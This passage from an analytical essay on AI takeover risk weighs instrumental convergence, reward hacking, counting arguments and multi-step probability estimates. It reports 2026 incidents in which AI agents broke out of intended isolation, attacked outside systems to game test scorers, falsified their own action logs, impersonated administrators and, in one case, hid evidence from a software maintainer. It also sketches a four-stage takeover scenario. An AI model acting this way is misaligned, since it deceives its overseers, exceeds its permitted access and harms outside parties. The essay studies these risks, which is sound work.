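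The second premise is much weaker for some goals than for others. Grace notes that a goal might be easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. An AI that only had to finish a report by this evening would have little use for a larger share of the world's energy. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and argues that the idea is perhaps too murky to have made any real predictions. "Most goals" does mean very little until we know which goals count and how an AI would acquire them. A narrower version of the premise is the easiest to defend: an AI that consistently pursues an open-ended, long-term goal has a reason to seek power. So a lot depends on whether training produces such an AI.

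### Christiano's argument about training

In his Toronto lectures of November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect AI to learn one particular wrong goal, getting a high score. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said training rewards AI for scoring well on whatever task it has rather than teaching it to help people.

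Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and that is usually helpful behaviour. But if a company asks a model to repair a program and then tests the result, the model can pass either by repairing the program or by fooling the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. When a task is too hard to solve honestly, only cheating scores well, so training strengthens the cheating. Companies can build better graders, but more capable models find subtler ways to cheat, and people struggle to judge work they could not have done themselves. An AI that ended up aiming for high scores would also have a reason to take control of the grading and stop anyone from correcting its behaviour.

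Christiano thinks companies can manage this for a while. According to Patel, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. But Patel reports that he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

Rewarding high scores still does not necessarily produce an AI that aims for them. Training strengthens whatever a model was doing when it scored well, which might be working carefully without aiming for the score. Only evidence about real models can show whether they learn to aim for high scores, and the incidents of 2026 provide some.

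### Whether useful AI would have dangerous goals

Grace's main objection to the first premise is that "goal-directed" has several meanings. The most dangerous is utility maximization, which means always choosing the action with the best expected outcome according to one consistent set of preferences. A utility maximizer that wanted a room at 68 degrees would do more than adjust the heating. It might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire if these made the right temperature slightly more certain. A thermostat also steers towards 68 degrees, but it only adjusts the heating.

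Every real system falls short of perfect maximization, which would take an impossible amount of computation. Grace thinks that many useful systems could behave much like a thermostat. A cleaning robot, for example, might follow a huge list of rules for what to do in each situation. It would have no tendency to look for strange new ways to clean the house or to make itself more consistent.

Grace also doubts that the market favours maximizers. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who might do anything to help the company succeed. If maximizers are hard to use without causing damage, customers have a reason to avoid them. She accepts that companies may still build AI that is more goal-directed than is good for society, since some of the damage falls on other people.

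Some theorists expect AI to turn itself into a maximizer, because inconsistent preferences leave a system worse off and a clever system would correct them. Grace replies that a system that corrects its preferences one at a time need not end up with consistent ones. For example, someone might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. These preferences are circular. Deciding that oranges and pears are equally good does not break the circle, because apples still beat bananas, bananas are now as good as pears, and pears still beat apples.

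Four years later this objection is somewhat weaker. Grace described one future in which it would hold, where most customers want systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world. Companies now compete to sell agents that work alone for hours or days, and in 2026 some agents found ways to reach their goals that nobody would have put on a list of rules. But a system can search inventively for a way to finish a task and still stop when the task is over. The market has clearly rewarded inventiveness, though it is much less clear that it rewards a drive to control everything, since hardly any customer would want to pay for that.

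### Whether small errors in an AI's goals would be disastrous

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so an AI that had nearly all of them could still create a worthless future. His example is an AI that does not share the human dislike of boredom and repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that AI tends not to make errors as big as leaving out a whole value. For example, AI that has learned from many photographs almost never leaves out the nose when it draws a face, though a child drawing from memory might.

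She adds that people's values differ, so some range of values around one's own must be acceptable. An AI within that range might govern no worse than other people would. Developers then need to get the AI's values close enough to fall within the range, and with more data they should get closer.

Alarmed readers can answer that an AI that generates faces produces typical ones, whereas a maximizer looks for whatever scores highest by the standard it has learned. That option may score highest only because of an error in the standard, so small errors matter more the harder an AI searches. This argument is strong for maximizers but much weaker for the limited systems Grace has in mind.

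Christiano's argument avoids the problem because it does not depend on small errors. An AI that aims for high scores has learned something that happened to match human values during training, not a slightly inaccurate copy of them. Grace accepts a related worry, that training might accidentally create a system that only pretends to have the goals its developers wanted. Its real goals could then be almost anything.

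In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) makes a stronger case for scepticism. He argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that an AI with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, developers would only need to make AI reliably obedient, which looks easier than giving it a full set of human values. But the inputs that matter most are situations in which an AI could actually take control, and nobody can safely create such a situation to test it.

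### Whether anyone can count possible goals

Some people defend the third premise with a counting argument. A scheming AI would pretend to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. It could have any of a huge number of goals, while an AI that doesn't scheme must have one of relatively few acceptable goals. Since both would behave well during training, proponents conclude that training will probably produce a schemer.

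Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this counting argument because the same reasoning would show that machine learning cannot work. Suppose a program has learned from labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs and must now label 20 new ones. There are 2^20, or about a million, ways to label them, and only 211 get at least 18 right. If every way were equally likely, the program would have about one chance in 5,000 of getting at least 18 right. Programs routinely do that well because training strongly favours some solutions over others, which counting does not take into account.

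This objection refutes the simple counting argument. Defenders of a more modest version argue that many different goals would fit the training and that nobody knows which of them training is most likely to produce, so developers should not be confident of getting the one they wanted. They add that researchers had to learn how to stop programs from just memorizing their training examples, and have had little practice at preventing scheming. That is a fair reason to be uncertain, but it does not show that scheming is likely.

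A video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues helps clarify the third premise. They trained an AI to collect a coin always placed at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway. Placing the coin randomly in a small percentage of the training levels largely fixed the problem. So training can produce unintended goals, and developers can sometimes correct them easily once they know what is wrong.

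Belrose and Pope's criticism does not affect Christiano's argument, because he does not assume that all goals are equally likely. He names one wrong goal and explains why training would favour it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

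Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of faults in the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them anyway. METR had an AI classify the reasons that 100 agents wrote down when they joined the attack at its busiest time. Each agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
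|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One acknowledged this but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, although one agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of some private data because it thought this would manipulate a real person. No agent tried to alert a human, and METR found only three to six that had considered it.

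At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it. In every case METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. They also tried to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide anything from people. Much of this effort was pointless. The agents thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not set it up to do so. They could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours.

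The finding about concealment is tentative. METR left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model's account was misleading. METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### The Claude incidents

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them.

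Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described the first three incidents. The company said Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation because it was based on Claude's own account of its beliefs. Further analysis suggested that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

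The models differed in how they responded to signs that they were attacking something real. Anthropic re-ran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued when the signs were clearer and stopped only when they were unmistakable. An internal research model had stopped during the original incident as soon as it concluded that it was on the real internet, but it continued in most re-runs. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack.

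Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. Less reassuringly, when researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

Anthropic was judging its own product, though METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently. The assessment also leaves out the case that Christiano described in Toronto, which happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In that case, Field reports, a Claude agent published malicious code, hid the evidence from the person who maintained the software, and created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade them. This is a much clearer case of deceiving a human than METR found at OpenAI. Anthropic said in September that it still had to assess it.

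### Unwanted means or reckless work

To alarmed readers, the incidents look like instrumental convergence in practice. Nobody asked the OpenAI agents to collect login details or break into another company, but they did both because it seemed useful. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in gaining infrastructure or access in general. The agents' preoccupation with the scorer also fits Christiano's argument, since it is hard to explain in a system that had learned only careful habits. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes Christiano's takeover scenario as the Hugging Face incident "on steroids", with a swarm of agents first gaining control of the company that made it. The agents in such a scenario would not need to value power for its own sake. If they were capable enough, they might take control as another unwanted means to an end.

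Sceptics think the agents pursued their assigned tasks recklessly. In the tests, the agents were told to hack, ran without the usual safeguards, and in many cases had no legitimate way to succeed. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats both sets of incidents mainly as failures of containment. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But poor containment explains only how the agents reached real systems, not why they continued once there. Anthropic also says that Claude should behave appropriately when other protections fail.

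Developers also seem able to reduce this recklessness. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This supports Grace's view that companies have reasons to correct such behaviour, although 30% is still high. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation, so it is unclear how well the result applies to the real world.

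Instrumental convergence fits the agents' attitude to their own survival less well. Avoiding shutdown is a standard example of something that helps with almost any goal, yet a number of OpenAI's agents ended or endangered their own runs to get information for the others. A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that several of them thought their own tasks were already lost, so they had little reason to keep running. But a theory that can explain both self-preservation and self-sacrifice does not predict much, which is close to Arepo's complaint.

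The evidence fits both readings, and neither requires the agents to have had a lasting aim to rule. The OpenAI agents' project was to pass a test, although some gave their notes to others before their time ran out, so the project continued after the agents that began it had stopped. An AI that wanted lasting control would presumably also seek power during unrelated tasks, or try to keep it after the test had stopped mattering. Anthropic searched millions of records for similar incidents and found none as severe, while METR's investigation did not cover whether the OpenAI agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. A clean record cannot rule out an aim to gain lasting control, because an AI with that aim might wait until its chances were better, as in the example of the off switch.

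The incidents therefore support Christiano's claim about training better than they support the inference that such training could lead to takeover. They show that AI trained on scores can go to great lengths to pass a single test, including doing things it has described as out of bounds. An AI would have a reason to take permanent control only if it cared about something that continued after the test.

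## Whether an AI that sought control could win it

An AI that wanted lasting control would have to take it from people who could switch it off. Paul Christiano described one way this might happen on Patel's podcast, and Häggström summarizes the stages:

1. A group of AI agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company.
2. The agents copy themselves to outside computers, until billions of superhumanly capable copies are running.
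3. The copies take control of the infrastructure of the internet.
4. They overthrow the US government.

Bearish forecasters doubt that any AI could get through all four stages before people stopped it.

### The bullseye argument

In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared AI development to shooting at two targets: an AI that doesn't want to kill or enslave humanity, and an AI that could conquer the planet. Alarmed forecasters stress how easily developers could miss the first target. Titotal replies that the second is also very small. The world already contains eight billion people, each a general intelligence, and none of them could take it over.

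| | Could not win control | Could win control |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not want control** | Flawed tool | Friendly superman |
| **Wants control** | Warning shot | Human extinction or enslavement |

Titotal expects AI to remain incapable of taking over for a very long time. A takeover would involve several extremely difficult steps, and all complex software has bugs. Developers find the bugs that affect an AI's normal work, but they may never notice those that would ruin a plan for conquest. An AI could be good at its work and still have such flaws, just as Bobby Fischer excelled at chess while believing wild conspiracy theories.

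Failed attempts to take control would make later ones harder. In one of titotal's stories, only one AI in a million is friendly and nearly all want control, but only one in a billion could win it. If even a small fraction of the others tried, the first attempts would almost certainly fail. People would then monitor AIs more closely and do more safety research, or ban the design altogether. An AI that wanted control and could win it would have to appear before weaker AIs had alerted people to the danger.

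The story treats each AI's ability as if it were drawn at random, but AIs in general become more capable over time, sometimes very fast. Bensinger and colleagues point out that in Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. If the ability to seize power rose as steeply, there might be few or no warning shots.

An AI might also wait until it was strong enough to win. Titotal answers that waiting is risky, because a more powerful AI with different goals could appear first. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning now and would have a 60% chance in a year if nobody replaced it before then. Waiting gives it better odds unless the chance of replacement is above about 83%. AI companies replace their models often, so some desperate early attempts are plausible. But an AI that expected its successor to share its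 goals would have no reason to hurry.

### Being good at everything at once

A reader who agreed with titotal added that an AI would need to be close to the best in the world at everything a takeover requires, including strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and running large organizations. No human is close to that good at all of them. If a takeover required eight abilities, and an AI had a one-in-ten chance of being good enough at each, independent of the others, its chance of having all eight would be one in 100 million. If the abilities always came together, the chance would be one in ten.

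The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that abilities tend to rise together. The AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills. This is true across generations of models, but it doesn't show that any one model is near the top in every field. Today's models are still much better at work that a computer can check than at work that calls for judgement.

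An AI may not need to be good at everything, because copies of it could each specialize, for example in strategy, hacking or engineering. Titotal also expects specialists to beat a generalist, just as a relay team of a champion runner, cyclist and swimmer would beat the best triathlete. But titotal imagines another AI managing the specialists, and people replacing that manager if it rebels. That is reassuring only if people notice the rebellion in time and still control the specialists.

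Another reader objected that companies will deliberately train AI in most of the relevant skills, because running a multinational corporation takes much the same abilities as seizing power. This is a good answer to the comparison with Fischer, because planning and persuasion are central to both business and conquest, while conspiracy theories have nothing to do with chess. But an AI attempting a coup would face opposition from the banks, courts and police that support a corporation. It also might well get no second attempt if the coup failed, whereas a company can survive a string of failed products.

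### Intelligence and power

Even an AI with all the necessary skills would need the means to use them. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a more capable AI is not automatically more powerful. They think human power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence, because people today have much the same brains as people 20,000 years ago but far more control over their surroundings.

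On this view, an AI in a data centre has only the power that people give it or that it steals, so people can limit its power without limiting its intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods that engineers already use, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a program access only to what its task requires.

The Substack essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology* treats this as central to the disagreement, but predicts that the profit motive and the arms race between the US and China will push AI past many of the obstacles. That seems likely, because an agent that can't spend money or change files is less useful, which gives companies a reason to grant more access than is safe.

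The 2026 incidents were an early test of such precautions, and the results were poor. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, and Anthropic thought its models had no internet access. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI also confirmed in September that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission months earlier, which the company had not noticed at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still holds, because breaking into a website did not give the agents lasting power. But the incidents make it harder to believe that ordinary precautions will keep much more capable systems from gaining power.

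### Experiments and physical work

Pinker also objects that intelligence can't replace knowledge of the world, which people get only by observation and experiment. Titotal's example is Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligence could work out general relativity from a few frames of webcam video of a falling apple. Titotal thinks this is impossible because the information isn't in the video. A key fact about gravity is that all masses attract each other, but no webcam could detect the pull between ordinary objects.

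Some calculations are also too large for any computer. Simulating a molecule exactly with the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics requires storing a value for every possible combination of its electrons' positions. With 100 positions in each of the three dimensions, one electron needs a million values and two need a million million. The 14 electrons in a single nitrogen molecule need 10^84, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead and test the results in a laboratory. An AI that needed a new weapon or a microscopic factory would have to do the same, which would take time and might lead to its discovery.

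This is a strong objection to takeover plans that depend on inventing exotic technology in secret, but a much weaker one to Christiano's scenario, which starts with hacking, a skill AI can practise on computers millions of times. According to Patel, Christiano thinks people might have very little chance of competing with or controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

Yet an AI that took over soon would still need people to do physical work. Patel reports that Ege Erdil, debating Kokotajlo, predicted that by next year AI would control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Robots like that could not keep power stations and chip factories running by themselves. Workers might refuse to cooperate, though rulers also depend on other people's labour and get it through pay, persuasion and threats. Needing workers would give an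 AI a reason to keep people alive, so for the next few years this need is a better argument against extinction than against takeover.

### Rival AIs

An AI seeking control would also face other AIs. Titotal imagines a world with 1,000 safe AIs for every rebellious one, all equally powerful. In that world, advances in AI would not help the rebels, because their opponents would improve just as much.

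The economist Robin Hanson thinks rival AIs would restrain one another even if nobody had built them to do so. He expects many competing AIs, none able to overpower all the rest. Each would benefit from laws that protected it from the others, as people do. Hanson also expects AIs that fill human jobs to think and act roughly as humans do. In "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" (Quillette, 2023), he calls many fears about AI unfounded or overblown, and attributes them partly to prejudice against artificial minds and partly to fear of change.

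Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, thinks Hanson takes too much for granted about the legal and social incentives that protect people, and that training an AI to fit into the human economy doesn't guarantee that its values will be similar to human ones. A commenter in *linkpost robin hanson why not wait on ai risk*, an online discussion of Hanson's views, notes that European colonial powers often cut their native allies out of the deals they made, even though those powers competed furiously and even fought each other. The commenter suggests that AIs could do the same to people.

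So rivalry would protect AIs from each other, but it would protect people only if some of the powerful AIs were on their side. Hanson's argument therefore depends partly on how well developers shape their AIs' goals. If companies train their models in similar ways, the 1,000 guards could have the same fault as the AI they are guarding against.

OpenAI's agents are the best evidence so far about how AIs behave in large groups. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how agents worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The agents debated, pressured one another and chose leaders, and new groups formed after earlier ones had been wiped out. None of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alert a human, which weakens the hope that AIs will police each other. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach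 and Law, 2026) concludes that making each model well behaved on its own isn't enough.

But nearly all those agents were copies of one model, and many shared the same reason to cheat, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how competing companies' AIs would behave. They weren't very shrewd either, since they attacked another company to pass a test that they could have passed by handing in their answers. Smith notes that Ramez Naam, in a follow-up to his September post, has argued that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. The incidents show that AIs can cooperate in large numbers without anyone arranging it, but a takeover would require much more.

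### Whether people would heed a warning

The bullseye argument also assumes that people would respond to failed attempts. Titotal expected a huge public outcry after even one deliberate murder by an AI. The 2026 incidents were much milder, and most of the agents involved were trying to pass a test, so those incidents are only a partial guide to how people would react to an attempted takeover.

People can respond to a warning sign only after they find out about it. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In late May they began posing as an administrator, in one case by creating an account with a Cyrillic letter in place of the identical-looking Latin one. The public learned of this only in September, although OpenAI had apparently known for months. Moody objects to calling the agents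 "rogue" because the word treats software as human and obscures other issues. That objection is reasonable, but it also shows why people may not agree on how to respond to a warning, since those who see a rebellion will want a different remedy from those who see a badly run test.

Still, many people became alarmed. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", in a post that got 170 million views. Smith (2026) wrote in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that AI safety "hit the big time" that week, though he thought that sceptics and China were not yet properly scared.

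Binding rules have come more slowly. Görgen reports that on 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority can receive reports or impose penalties under it. In late November, Rubenstein was still urging US states to protect their citizens unless Congress acted (*The Myth of Inevitability*, 2026). The public did not ignore the warnings, but defences have strengthened far less quickly than titotal's argument requires.

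One strong response to a failed takeover might not be enough. If AI's ability to seize power doubles every six months, and a failed attempt leads to defences that make a takeover ten times as hard, AI would catch up after 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months. Titotal accepts that humanity can win through such defences only if they raise the difficulty faster than AI's capabilities can catch up, but adds that people could also win by banning AI entirely and enforcing the ban.

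Christiano doubts that AI companies could easily slow down after a warning, because their security is weak and China or another rival might steal their most powerful systems and carry on. He also thinks governance is probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, takes this to mean that they would likely notice too late.

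### Handing over control step by step

AI might also gain control without trying to seize it. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) agrees with the sceptics that, for now, AI's unreliability protects against a sudden takeover. But he expects people to make AI reliable by rebuilding their work around it, and this worries him more than a rebellion does.

Skorburg uses Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, as an example of how reliability spreads. The company began in suburban Phoenix, where the weather is sunny and the new roads form a grid. Because its cars were reliable there, it could put them on the road and collect the data it needed to handle harder conditions. By June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. An office could similarly simplify its work until AI could do it dependably.

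A company could hand control to AI through steps that might each be sensible, letting it approve small payments, then large ones, then whole budgets, while competitors did the same. After some years, there might be nobody left who understood the business well enough to run it. An AI that wanted control might get it most safely by being useful. The bullseye argument offers little reassurance in this case, because the AI would never have to be good at seizing power, and there would be no failed attempt to alert anyone.

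People who delegate work to an AI can still overrule it or stop using it, so delegation is not in itself a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI. That would keep people in charge as long as they understood the work well enough to spot a bad decision and could reverse it without too much harm. Both conditions become harder to meet as people depend more on AI. The main advantage of handing over work gradually is that people have many chances to stop.

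### If there is no intelligence explosion

In a November 2026 essay, Noah Smith asks whether an intelligence explosion would matter. He increasingly doubts that AI safety discussions should centre on whether AI will soon improve itself and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion.

An intelligence explosion would make takeover easier. It could put one company's AI so far ahead that no rival could restrain it, and it would shorten the time between the first warning and the first AI capable of taking over. If progress is slow, competitors have time to catch up and people can test their defences against weaker systems. So a forecaster who doesn't expect an explosion has good reason to find titotal and Hanson more convincing.

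Hanson has argued, based on earlier changes in the pace of economic growth, that the transition to an economy dominated by AI would take roughly a decade. He considers that plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal problems with AI's goals. The blog post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether past trends can support that prediction. Even if the transition does take a decade, ordinary tests could miss an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win control.

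One sceptic in the online discussion *Why are we worried about ASI* accuses alarmed people of a bait and switch. When pressed about an intelligence explosion, the sceptic says, they reply that there would be other problems even without one, but those turn out to be small ones that society can deal with in normal ways. The complaint is fair for many accidents and crimes involving AI. It is not fair for a gradual loss of control or a deal among AIs that excludes people, because these are large problems that could arise without an explosion.

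Williams says that even in their best arguments, the sceptics do not dispute the direction of change. An AI that could take control in 2045 would be as dangerous as one that could in 2028, unless people had used the extra 17 years to learn how to control it. Slower progress gives them a better chance of learning this, but they might also come to depend on AI in that time.

People who reject the idea of an intelligence explosion therefore have reason to worry much less about a sudden takeover, but only a little less about a gradual one. The experts in the LEAP survey also thought slow progress would be safer than fast progress, though they didn't think it would be safe.

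## How the steps combine into a probability of takeover

If a takeover requires several things to happen, someone who mildly doubts each of them should strongly doubt that all of them will. Suppose there are three steps, and a forecaster gives the first a 50% chance and each later step a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of a takeover is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The second and third numbers are conditional probabilities, so the forecaster has to estimate them by imagining a world in which the earlier steps have already happened.

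### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), who was worried about AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he considers systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true.

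| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
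| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth row describes a takeover, so Carlsmith's estimate of takeover was 5.4%. The last premise asks how bad it would be.

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. For the first, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build an AI that would not seek power under any circumstances, but perhaps not so hard to build one that behaved well in the circumstances it actually met. For the second, a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of humanity losing control.

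Carlsmith considered these numbers uncertain. When he put in low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. When he left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he saw a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy the entire future of the human species. That figure has no 2070 deadline and is not tied to the six premises.

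### What superforecasters made of the same premises

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters how likely each of Carlsmith's premises was. He reports their answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones to the last three (25%, 5% and 40%).

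Those six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the superforecasters put the chance that all six premises were true at 1%. Some of the gap may arise because the median of many people's overall estimates need not equal the product of their medians for each premise. Still, a fivefold difference is a reason not to take either number too literally. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, supposing that AGI arrives by 2070. That question covers 130 more years, so the 6% doesn't contradict the 1%.

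Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust them on questions about the distant future. He also reasonably regards the last premise as largely a matter of ethics. Without it, Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 5.4% and the superforecasters' to 0.5%. Most of that tenfold gap comes from their disagreement about whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a takeover. The researcher Rohin Shah was much closer to Carlsmith. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then raised to about 4%.

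### Why the product can be too low

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people who multiply the probabilities of many steps usually get too low a result. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied 74%. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably failed to imagine how much he would have learned about Trump by then.

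The same mistake is easy to make when the steps share a cause. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the dangerous one, each of three steps has a 0.9 chance of happening, and in the safe one, each has a 0.1 chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is will give each step 0.5, and multiplying gives 0.125. But the true probability is the average of the two worlds:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

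Multiplying still works if the conditional probabilities are right. Once the first step has happened, the dangerous world is nine times as likely as the safe one, so the probability of the second step is 0.82. After both steps, the probability of the third is 0.89. The product, 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, is again 0.365. The error from using 0.5 for every step grows with the number of steps. With six steps, it gives 1.6% instead of the correct 27%.

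The shared cause isn't obvious in the case of AI. When Nate Soares pressed him on this, Carlsmith suggested very fast progress, or a civilization that is generally bad at handling such problems. He also doubted that the technical difficulty of controlling AI has much to do with when AI arrives or how well people respond. If he is right, the real error is smaller than in the example.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. If so, a takeover would nearly always follow damage on that scale. Carlsmith was sympathetic and had been thinking about raising his probability for this step. Doubling it from 40% to 80% would take his total to about 10% if nothing else changed. But dependence between steps can also make takeover less likely,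 since a disaster on that scale might finally make governments act.

A separate problem is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will say something near 50% for almost any step, so the result depends mainly on the number of steps. At 50% each, three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% lies between these. When Soares made his own estimates, he got 77% with three steps but 69% with six, and he thinks even 77% is too low.

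Carlsmith had already tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. But he chose those numbers to be consistent with his longer version, so the match is not independent support for the estimate.

Finally, there may be routes to catastrophe that don't require every premise to hold. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or use one that didn't look attractive. People might also hand over control gradually, with no trillion-dollar disaster along the way. Carlsmith treats his 5% as a lower bound for this reason, though he would add only a percentage point or two. If catastrophe had a 3% chance in the 95% of futures where at least one premise fails, the total would rise from 5% to about 8%.

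Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can still be a sound method. Carlsmith replied to Soares that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. For example, nobody should give a high probability to being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used this method all the time. A low product is a reason to check the later probabilities and look for missing routes to takeover, but it stands if those probabilities are reasonable and no routes are missing.

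### Multiplying the ways to survive

A low probability of disaster is also a high probability of safety. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that 5% amounts to about 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. Soares thinks people should have to multiply their way to that confidence as well. He offers an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if three things are true:

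1. People have at least 20 years to prepare (50%).
2. The technical problem of controlling AI is fairly easy (75%).
3. Researchers take the problem seriously and are competent at solving it (60%).

The chance of survival is then 22.5%, so a forecaster who sounds just as moderate as Carlsmith would put the chance of disaster at 77.5%. Soares says these are not his own numbers. But in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2022), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He thinks only a narrow range of possible futures avoids disaster.

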